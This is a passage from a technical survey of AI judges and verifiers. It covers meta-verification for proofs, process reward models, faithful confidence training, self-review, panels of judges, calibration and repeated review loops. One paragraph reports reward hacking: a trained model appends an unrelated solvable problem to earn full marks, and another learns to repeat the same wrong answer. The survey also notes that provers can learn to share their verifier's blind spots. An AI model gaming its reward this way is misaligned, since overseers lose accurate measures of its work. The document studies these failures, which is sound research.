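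The meta-verifier can't catch faults that a critique misses, but generating several critiques makes up for this if their misses are independent. If each critique has a 30% chance of finding a certain fault, eight independent critiques will all miss it only 6% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect that kind of fault, every critique will miss it and the meta-verifier will have nothing to assess. The proof then gets a score of 1 despite the fault, and the next verifier is trained on that wrong score.

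This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The only reported check is a statement that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", with no figures. A later section covers the further risks of training repeatedly on a system's own labels.

### When outside graders checked similar systems

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar design that was entered in the 2026 olympiad. Two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. Official graders awarded its submissions 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

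The system's own verifier had estimated about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards also gave about 32. The official score was 30. The whole discrepancy came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share. If both estimates included the full 28 points for the four solved problems, they gave the other two proofs about 4 points out of 14, compared with the official 2. The excess was small, but comparing the two estimates would not have revealed it because they agreed.

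The verifier could still rank proofs usefully. The search continued after the deadline and produced a new proof for Problem 6, which the verifier scored higher than the submitted one but did not accept. A panel of mathematicians unofficially gave the new proof 4 points out of 7, without access to the competition's marking scheme.

In *QED* (2026), a verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs in research mathematics, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. By the formula used earlier for judges with a perfect record, this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13%, if the proofs are treated as an independent sample. The experts checked only accepted proofs, so the result does not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

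### Teaching the prover to predict its verifier

DeepSeek's system includes another second layer, in which the model that writes a proof also grades it. When asked to do both at once, this prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for judging itself as the verifier would:

*R* = *R*_format · (0.76 *R*_proof + 0.24 *R*_self).

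*R*_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_self is a measure of how closely the prover's own score matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification grade for the prover's self-critique. A prover that writes a fatally flawed proof and correctly explains the flaw receives a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives 0. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1.

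This is close to asking whether a model can predict where an evaluation will go against it, except that the evaluation comes from a verifier inside the system. If the verifier misses an error, the prover gets the highest reward by missing it too.

Shao and colleagues tested the prover's self-assessment on problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. They generated 32 final proofs per problem and selected the one that the prover had scored highest. The selected proofs were much better than average, but the verifier used to train the prover also graded them. The self-assessment reward may not be essential for writing good proofs, since Moshkov and colleagues removed it and still reached the gold-medal threshold.

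### Critiques without ground truth

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, without human labels or known answers. They generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and had an open model, Qwen3-32B, mark every step as correct or incorrect. They then trained a smaller model on these marks.

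They compared several ways of improving the marks. In meta-critique, Qwen3-32B verifies a solution, criticises its own verification, then merges the two into a revised version. The critique can point out both errors the model missed and errors it invented. In the voting methods, the model verifies each solution 16 times and they take the majority verdict, either on the whole solution or on each step. A combined method applies the critique to a verification that agrees with the majority.

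The test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, if any. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. One version of the trained model gave only its judgements, and the other also gave its reasons.

| Source of the training labels | Model runs per solution | Judgements only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
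| One verification | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Verification, critique and merge | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One verification with the known answer | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The critique raised the score by about two points over a single verification, but voting helped more. Adding the critique to a vote on the whole solution raised the score by 0.3 points in one version and lowered it by 1.3 in the other, so it contributed little once the model had voted. Voting used about five times as many runs as the critique. The results don't include a three-run vote, so they don't show which method makes better use of the same compute.

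Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the synthetic labels. The step-by-step vote matched their hand labels on 89% of the steps, and the single verification matched them on 76%. They do not report this check for the critique.

The known answer helped less than voting on each step. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biased the verifier, which marked flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right and sound steps as incorrect when it was wrong.

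This method does not train the critic. Qwen3-32B is prompted to criticise its own work, and the second judges in the next section are also prompted. The smaller model learns from the results, but it learns to verify solutions, not to predict which verifications are wrong.

Rahman and colleagues later used the process reward model as the judge when training a problem-solving model. At first, the problem-solving model learned to append an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the judge gave full marks for the appended solution. Accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero while the reward reached its maximum. Strict rules on answer format stopped this, and the best version then averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, and it learned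 to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Predicting whether stated confidence is sincere

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state a confidence that matches their internal confidence. It estimates internal confidence by sampling more answers to the same question, usually 20, and having Qwen3-32B check how many are consistent with each sentence of the original answer. If 16 of the 20 are consistent with a sentence, the model's internal confidence in that sentence is 0.8.

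The main reward for a sentence is 1 − (*c* − *g*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *g* the internal one. Smaller rewards encourage correct answers, confidence that matches correctness, and the right format. The second layer then works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence in each sentence.
2. In a separate query, it predicts how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this prediction *F*_pred.
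3. The system calculates *F*_gold, the share of sentences for which *c* and *g* differ by less than 0.1.
4. It computes *Z* = 1 − (*F*_pred − *F*_gold)².

Suppose the model states confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 for two sentences with internal confidences of 0.85 and 0.4. Only the first stated confidence is within 0.1 of the internal one, so *F*_gold is 0.5. If the model predicted an *F*_gold of 0.9, *Z* is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

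The training method samples 32 answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If an answer's confidence is more faithful than average, the system multiplies that part of its lead by 1 + *Z*, rather than treating *Z* as a reward in itself. An accurate self-assessment can therefore increase the reinforcement of an already good answer, but can't make up for a poor one.

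Liu and colleagues measured the results with a faithfulness score, which averages 1 − |*c* − *g*| evenly over the model's range of internal confidence. The score is 1 when stated and internal confidence match perfectly, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They trained on one set of trivia questions and averaged the results over ten datasets. The Brier score in the table compares internal confidence with whether the answer was correct.

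| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama, with *Z* | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, with *Z* | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Adding *Z* improved faithfulness by 63% for Qwen, the headline result, and by 9% for Llama. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed for Qwen.

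The link with correctness is much weaker. Adding *Z* improved Qwen's Brier score but worsened Llama's, which at 0.26 is no better than always stating a confidence of 0.5. Faithfulness doesn't require correctness. If a model names the same wrong film director in all 20 extra answers, its internal confidence is 1. A stated confidence of 1 is then perfectly faithful, and a prediction that the two match is accurate, but anyone who looks up the film will overturn the answer.

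It is also unclear how much the models learned about themselves. Training changes the answers and their stated confidences, while the prediction in step 2 earns no reward of its own. Liu and colleagues report that these predictions became more accurate during training, but this can happen without better self-assessment. For example, a model that always predicts 0.9 will look more accurate as its faithfulness rises towards 0.9.

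Liu and colleagues warn that rewarding *Z* directly could let a model earn reward by stating poorly matched confidences and correctly predicting that they are poorly matched. In a test with Llama, replacing the faithfulness reward with *Z* gave a faithfulness of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.80 and 0.41 for the multiplier. Liu and colleagues also caution that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

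### Whose disagreement each layer predicts

These methods share the language of self-verification and metacognition, but their second layers have different targets.

| Second layer | What it learned to predict | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-verifier of Shao and colleagues | Whether the cited faults are real and justify the score | Mathematicians |
| Prover's self-assessment in the same system | The verifier's score for its proof | The verifier |
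| Critique step of Rahman and colleagues | Nothing, since it is only prompted | None |
| Self-prediction of Liu and colleagues | Whether stated confidence matches agreement among the model's answers | The model's own answers, compared by Qwen3-32B |

Only the meta-verifier learned from an outside authority's view of the judge's work, and even its labels grade the judge's critique, not the chance that its verdict will be overturned. A low grade for a critique may still predict a reversal, because a rejection based on invented faults is more likely to be wrong than one based on real faults. None of these papers measures how well these grades predict reversals.

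Researchers could test this directly on Kong and colleagues' 888 proofs. A meta-verifier without access to the expert annotations could grade each verifier's critiques, and the AUROC would measure how well its grades identify the verdicts that the experts overturn. Researchers would need to report acceptances and rejections separately, since a meta-verifier with DeepSeek's instructions should score little above 0.5 on the acceptances.

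## Adding a second judge or a panel

Training a meta-verifier requires critiques that experts have graded. It is easier to prompt an existing model to review a judge's verdict, or to have several models judge the same case and vote. Neither method uses new labels, so both depend on the added models making different mistakes from the first judge's.

### A model that reviews its own verdicts

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested second-level judges on 534 cases. In most, the judge read a prompt and a chatbot's answer and decided, for example, whether the answer was harmful, revealed personal data or was factually correct. One person labelled every case, so a verdict counted as overturned if it conflicted with that label.

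The test used six models: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-NeMo 12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each model judged the cases under three different prompts. It then received the original task and its own full output, with instructions to check the reasoning and correct any errors. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of flagged answers that were actually bad with the share of bad answers that were flagged.

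Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after the review. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, lost the most. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost 0.01 on average, which with evenly balanced labels is about five more errors in 534 cases. A drop that small in any one model could be chance, since the judges sometimes changed their verdicts between runs even with randomness turned off. The drop across nearly all combinations is better evidence of a real decline.

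Biskupski and Kleber cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language models often fail to improve their answers without outside feedback. The proposed explanation is that the first response already fits the task well, so a follow-up prompt only disrupts the reasoning. GPT-4o also had little left to correct, since its best F1 score before the review was 0.96.

A reviewer that makes the verdicts worse could still help predict errors. Suppose a judge makes 21 errors in 534 cases, and its reviewer changes 15 verdicts, correcting 5 errors and introducing 10. The number of errors rises to 26. But 5 of the 15 changed verdicts (33%) were originally wrong, compared with 16 of the other 519 (3%). A change is therefore a strong warning sign, but the original verdict is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the operator should send those 15 cases to a person instead of accepting the reviewer's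 changes.

### Discarding doubtful verdicts

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) used reviewers to select verdicts instead of rewriting them. GPT-4o-mini judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where a verdict is correct if it matches an objective label. Two reviewers, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each verdict with its explanation and scored it from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as accuracy and logical soundness. The best version of the system kept a verdict only if the weighted average of each reviewer's scores was above 4.5.

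GPT-4o-mini was right on 61.7% of all pairs, and 77.3% of the verdicts the system kept were right. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own verdicts with a simpler rubric, 68.9% of the kept verdicts were right.

| | Self-review | Selection by two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The judge itself | The judge's own model and a second model |
| What happens to a doubtful verdict | The reviewer rewrites it | The system discards it |
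| Meaning of "correct" | Matches one person's label | Matches an objective label |
| Starting point | F1 of up to 0.96 | 61.7% correct |
| Comparison | All cases before and after review | Kept verdicts against all verdicts |
| Result | 0.01 lower for GPT-4o | 15.6 percentage points higher |

The two results are compatible because the second system practises selective prediction. It keeps only some verdicts, so its accuracy can rise without any verdict being corrected. Li and colleagues measure only the share of kept verdicts that are correct, but their figures limit the possible coverage, which is the share of all verdicts kept. On knowledge questions, 79.07% of the kept verdicts were correct, which is possible only if the system kept 43 or 86 of the 154. The same arithmetic for the other subjects gives a total coverage of at most 67%.

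Part of the two reviewers' lead over the single-reviewer baseline could come from stricter selection, because the baseline may have kept a different share of the verdicts. Li and colleagues also chose the two models that had done best on the same 350 verdicts, which favours the result.

A stronger reviewer helped a weak judge much more than self-review did. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 50.3% of the pairs, about chance. After it reviewed its own verdicts, 51.8% of those it kept were right. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, the figure was 67.8%. An operator who can afford GPT-4o could also have it judge the pairs directly, and its accuracy on that task would be a fairer comparison.

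Discussion between reviewers worked less well than separate scoring. When the two reviewers could see each other's assessments, 72.6% of the kept verdicts were right, and adding a third model to summarise the discussion lowered this to 65.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that opinions converge during discussion, although hard cases benefit from different views. Silva and colleagues list shared biases between models as one of the main limits of meta-judging.

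### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual argument for a panel comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far AI judges' errors are from being independent.

The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a woman is playing the violin" neither implies nor contradicts "a woman is giving a concert". In the main test, 100 people labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge's verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

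The measure of independence is the effective number of votes. For a given judge, let *e* be 1 on the cases it gets wrong and 0 on the others. Suppose that *e* has the same variance *v* for each of *k* judges, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of φ. The variance of the share of judges who are wrong is then

(1/*k*²) × [*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)φ*v*] = *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*.

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

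*n*_eff = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

If φ is 0, every judge adds a full vote, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

*n*_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18.

Adding more judges with the same correlation would achieve little, because the formula can never exceed 1/φ.

| Judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
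| Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.37 | 2.56 |

The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated. A second method that drops this assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated votes with the same error rates but otherwise independent errors. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

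On three other datasets, the shortfall was 14.0, 7.6 and 6.8 points, and the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Identifying the best judge requires labelled cases, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for an operator who has none.

Models from different developers still made correlated errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

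Disputed labels explain some of the correlation between the judges' errors, but not all of it. If people split 51 to 49 on an item, the majority label is close to arbitrary, and all the judges that pick the other answer are counted as wrong together. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

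The simulation may also understate how much of the shortfall difficulty explains, because it sorts items into only three levels. With ten levels, that share rose from 6.8% to 13.5%, and a finer measure might raise it further.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement within a panel can show which verdicts are risky, even if the panel adds little accuracy. The majority verdict of Kohli's nine judges was right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, breaks this down by vote.

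| Vote | Items | Majority right | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 91% | 100% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 79% | 100% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |
| Split between all three labels | 111 | 54% | about 85% |

Flagging every item with a dissenting vote would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would also flag 430 items that the majority got right. This rule predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.65. Ranking the items by how divided the votes were raises the AUROC to 0.72.

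Neither rule can find the 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed. Nine independent judges would almost never all make the same error, so an operator who assumed independence would treat a 9% risk as negligible.

Disagreement between judges also helps predict disagreement between people. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles written by native speakers from 62 communities and tested AI models on them. Native speakers scored many of the answers, and two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored most of the rest. To check the judges, the researchers also had them score 4,018 answers that two people had already scored.

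When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the two people also disagreed 27% of the time, which was 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed (about 3%). Disagreement between judges is therefore a good sign that a case is disputed. In the other 73% of cases where the judges disagreed, the two people agreed with each other, so one of the judges was wrong by their standard.

Agreement between the judges was less informative. They shared about two-thirds of their errors, so comparing their verdicts would miss most of their mistakes. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Relying on the judges would have made these two models, the most accurate in the benchmark, look better than they were.

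The judges also rejected some acceptable answers. Each rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had marked as valid alternatives to the reference answer, but only about 5% of those marked simply as correct. Both judges used the same reference answer, which may have contributed to these mistakes.

### Confident errors that other judges repeat

An operator might expect a second judge to help most when the first is confidently wrong, because the first judge's confidence gives no warning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined such errors in JEV, the cheap judge that returns only probabilities, and in Perplexity's Decider, a similar model. It compared both with three conventional judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

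The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and a rating counted as wrong if it differed from the rounded average of the human ratings. The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and compared them with the three conventional judges' ratings of the same cases. Of those 252 ratings, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

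Some repetition would occur even if the judges' errors were independent. For example, if a judge often gives 3 when people give 4, it will sometimes repeat another judge's mistaken 3 by coincidence. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the rate of such coincidences from how often each conventional judge gave the same wrong rating on other cases with the same criterion and human label. The expected rate was 50.3% for JEV's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's.

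More expensive versions of the three judges repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors, so paying for a stronger model from the same developers would not have solved the problem. The Decider's results were less uniform, and on one dataset of learners' essays the other judges repeated its errors no more often than expected.

Disputed cases may also explain part of this pattern. Six of the datasets had several human ratings for each case, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors in those datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which would lead every AI judge to make the same mistake.

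The judges' shared errors left little for a panel to correct. The median of their ratings was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Passing JEV's doubtful cases to a conventional judge often saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

### Calibrating the whole panel

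These results are mostly about accuracy. A panel may help more when the operator wants a reliable probability and has labelled cases to learn how much each vote should count. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that the operator should in that case keep the whole panel, including its weak judges, instead of selecting the most accurate ones.

Let *Y* be the correct label, coded as 0 or 1, and let *X* be the judges' votes. The lowest squared loss that any method can achieve using those votes is E[Var(*Y* | *X*)], the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the votes are known. In theory, adding votes can reduce this uncertainty but cannot increase it. Li states this for judges whose errors are independent, but the proof does not require independence. A redundant judge leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and a method that weights the votes perfectly will ignore that judge.

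Even a judge that is usually wrong can help. Li gives each judge a weight of log(α/β), where α is the number of labelled cases it got right plus one, and β is the number it got wrong plus one. A judge that gets 69 of 98 cases right has a weight of log(70/30), or 0.85. One that gets 29 right has a weight of −0.85, so its vote for answer A counts the same as the first judge's vote for answer B. This weighting applies the one-half rule to a whole judge instead of a single verdict.

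These weights assume that judges make errors independently, so the combined probability is overconfident when a large panel shares errors. On JudgeBench, the combined probability from 38 judges had a log loss of 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from always giving a probability of 0.5. Keeping only the three most accurate judges reduced the loss to 0.50. Li then used the labelled cases to fit a curve that converts the combined score into a calibrated probability.

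After this step, the full panel performed best. The table gives the log loss on cases not used in the fitting. The labels for these cases are the benchmarks' own and do not always come from human votes.

| Benchmark | Judges | Full panel | Five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
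| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel of 53 judges also beat the three most accurate judges on every benchmark. In the main comparisons, it lost only to the ten most accurate judges on LLMBar, by a small margin. On JudgeBench, it beat a panel with one judge from each of nine families.

However, these losses are suspiciously low. A log loss of 0.016 means the right answer typically got a probability of about 98%. But JudgeBench's original judges were right only 54% to 84% of the time, and the weighted vote was right on 74% of pairs before calibration. Li reports that calibration raised accuracy above 99% while leaving the order of the cases almost unchanged. That could happen only if nearly all the errors had been on the same side of the threshold.

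One explanation is that the data gave the correct answer the same code in every pair, so the fitted curve could learn to favour that code regardless of the judges' verdicts. This would also explain why another method, which Li dismisses as having memorised the labelled cases, had a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. Memorising one half of the data should not lower the loss on the other half. Until someone repeats the experiment with the correct answer coded at random, these numbers are little evidence that weak judges help.

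Kohli's data give a more modest example of calibration. Suppose an operator uses the vote table above to estimate the chance that each majority verdict is right. If the operator uses the probabilities expected from independent judges, the Brier score is about 0.24, which is worse than the 0.20 from assigning every verdict the panel's average accuracy of 72%. Using the observed frequencies instead lowers the score to about 0.18. That figure is optimistic because the frequencies are tested on the same 1,000 items they came from, but only slightly, because the table has just six rows to fit.

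Here calibration improves the error predictor without changing any verdicts. Labels improved the panel's accuracy much less. When Kohli weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on labelled items, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that also accounted for correlations between judges raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on one dataset but lowered it by 2.5 on another.

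An operator with a few hundred labelled cases can therefore use a panel to estimate how likely a verdict is to be right, even if the panel's majority vote is no more accurate than one good judge. But Li found that calibration learned on easy cases worked much less well on hard ones, because the same combined score meant a different chance of being right in each group.

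## What happens when review is repeated

An operator can repeat a review instead of adding more judges, each time asking for corrections to the latest result. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) model this loop with two states. The result, a verdict or an answer to a question, is either correct or wrong. Each review turns a correct result wrong with probability *c* and a wrong result correct with probability *w*. In this section, overturning a result means changing it, and a reference answer determines whether the change was right.

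### Where the accuracy settles

Let *a* be the accuracy before a review. The accuracy afterwards is the share of results that were correct and stayed correct, plus the share that the review fixed:

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w* = *w* + (1 − *w* − *c*)*a*.

Accuracy stops changing when *a*′ = *a*, which gives the limit

*L* = *w*/(*w* + *c*).

Since *L* satisfies the same equation, subtracting it from both sides gives

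*a*′ − *L* = (1 − *w* − *c*)(*a* − *L*).

Each review therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − *w* − *c*. Accuracy approaches the limit from one side if this factor is positive, and alternates between the two sides if it is negative. The two invented loops below both start at 80% accuracy.

| | *c* = 0.1, *w* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.7, *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy at the start | 80% | 80% |
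| After one review | 76% | 42% |
| After two | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| After three | 71.2% | 51.1% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 56.25% |
| Results that each review changes at the limit | 13.3% | 78.75% |

The last row shows that results can keep changing while accuracy stays the same. At the limit in the left-hand loop, each review makes 10% of the correct results wrong and corrects 20% of the wrong ones. Each group is 6.7% of all results, so accuracy stays the same even though 13.3% of results change.

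Accuracy keeps alternating only if *c* and *w* are both 1, so that every review reverses every result. If both are 0, nothing changes. In all other cases accuracy converges, though possibly to a lower value than it started with. Each correction made with fresh labels is guaranteed to lower the squared loss, but this loop has no such guarantee because it uses no labels.

### When a review helps

Reviews raise accuracy if it starts below the limit and lower it if it starts above, however many reviews there are. The condition *a* < *L* is the same as

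*w*/*c* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng recommend repeating a review only when this inequality holds. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the right side rises steeply with accuracy. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a review that spoils more than 1 in 19 correct results will lower accuracy even if it fixes every error.

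The errors that accurate models make may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while the less accurate GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8%. At DeepSeek's rate, a review would lower its accuracy if more than about 1.1% of its correct answers were made wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives the same explanation for the risk to accurate reasoning models. This explanation also fits the result in the previous section, where a single second review lowered the scores of judges that were already accurate.

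Accuracy before and after a review isn't enough to work out *c* and *w*. Reitich cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review fixed between 0 and 9 wrong answers and spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones, and *w* could be anything from 0 to 1. To predict the next round, an operator has to record which results changed.

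The two rates also depend on what the reviewer sees. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. Reitich also had a judge choose between a current answer and three alternatives. The judge favored the first answer, so moving the current answer out of first place raised the estimate of *w* from 0.26 to 0.35 but also raised *c* from 0.02 to 0.08.

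If an outside check stops the loop from changing correct results, *c* is 0 and accuracy approaches 100% for any *w* above 0. With *w* = 0.2, five reviews would raise accuracy from 80% to 93%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of rise in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) when they used reference answers to protect correct results. A computer proof checker could also protect them, but an operator with such a check would have less need for a judge.

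### When the rates vary

The model assumes that *c* and *w* are the same for every case and every round. Suppose instead that the judge is always right on half of the cases, and reviews never change those verdicts. On the other half it starts at 60% accuracy, with *c* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.1. An operator who pools all the cases would measure *c* = 0.15 and *w* = 0.1 in the first round.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Actual overall accuracy | Prediction from pooled rates |
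|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| After one review | 100% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| After two | 100% | 30% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The prediction is exact for one round and then becomes less accurate. As the results for hard cases become incorrect, easy cases make up a larger share of the correct results, so the pooled *c* falls even though the rates for each individual case stay the same.

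Reitich measured this kind of error on arithmetic problems with five levels of complexity. For new problems with the same mix of levels, pooled rates predicted accuracy after a review with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. The average error was 7.1 points when all the problems came from one level, and separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers repeated repair of computer programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also attributes recovery from errors overwhelmingly to the task.

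Because cases vary, an operator has a reason to review only some of them. In one of Reitich's experiments, the estimated rates implied that a revision step would do harm at every level of complexity. Accuracy was 85% without the step and would have been 65% with it applied everywhere. An operator could use an error predictor to make this choice case by case. If a verdict has a risk *r* of being wrong, review helps when *w*/*c* > (1 − *r*)/*r*, where *w* is the chance that review corrects a wrong verdict and *c* is the chance that it overturns a correct one. With *c* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, the operator should review only verdicts with a risk above one third, provided the same rates apply to those risky cases.

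The rates can also change from round to round, which moves the limit, so the final accuracy can't be predicted from the early rounds. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their own solutions, kept those they approved and revised the rest. In later rounds they flagged a larger share of the wrong solutions but approved a far smaller share of the correct ones. Selection probably explains part of this drop, because the correct solutions a model approves leave the loop and the ones it has misjudged stay in. Overall, the loop fixed 10.8% of the solutions that were wrong at the start and broke 3.9% of those that were right. At those rates, it would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the solutions were right at the start.

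Yang and colleagues found more stable rates. They asked eight models the same questions repeatedly, each time showing only the previous answer. For Llama 3 8B, *c* and *w* stayed nearly constant over the rounds, and a curve calculated from one round closely matched the accuracy over five. They also set the starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and the final accuracy was the same each time, as the mathematical model predicts. The rates may have been more stable because no answers left the loop, so the mix of cases stayed the same.

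### Reviewing verdicts

In most research on repeated review, models revise answers rather than verdicts. The few studies that repeat verdicts suggest that judges rarely change them without new information. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), repeating the evaluation changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral follow-up prompt changed none. When *c* and *w* are this close to zero, wrong verdicts are as stable as right ones, so further reviews don't affect accuracy.

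*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each with randomness turned off. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

These were fresh runs, in which the judge did not see its earlier verdicts. For any one pair, the chance of a correct verdict is therefore the same whether the last verdict was right or wrong. So *w* = 1 − *c*, the factor is 0, and the expected accuracy stays the same from run to run. Fresh runs are useful mainly for voting. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. But as runs are added, the vote converges on the verdict the judge gives most often, which may be wrong.

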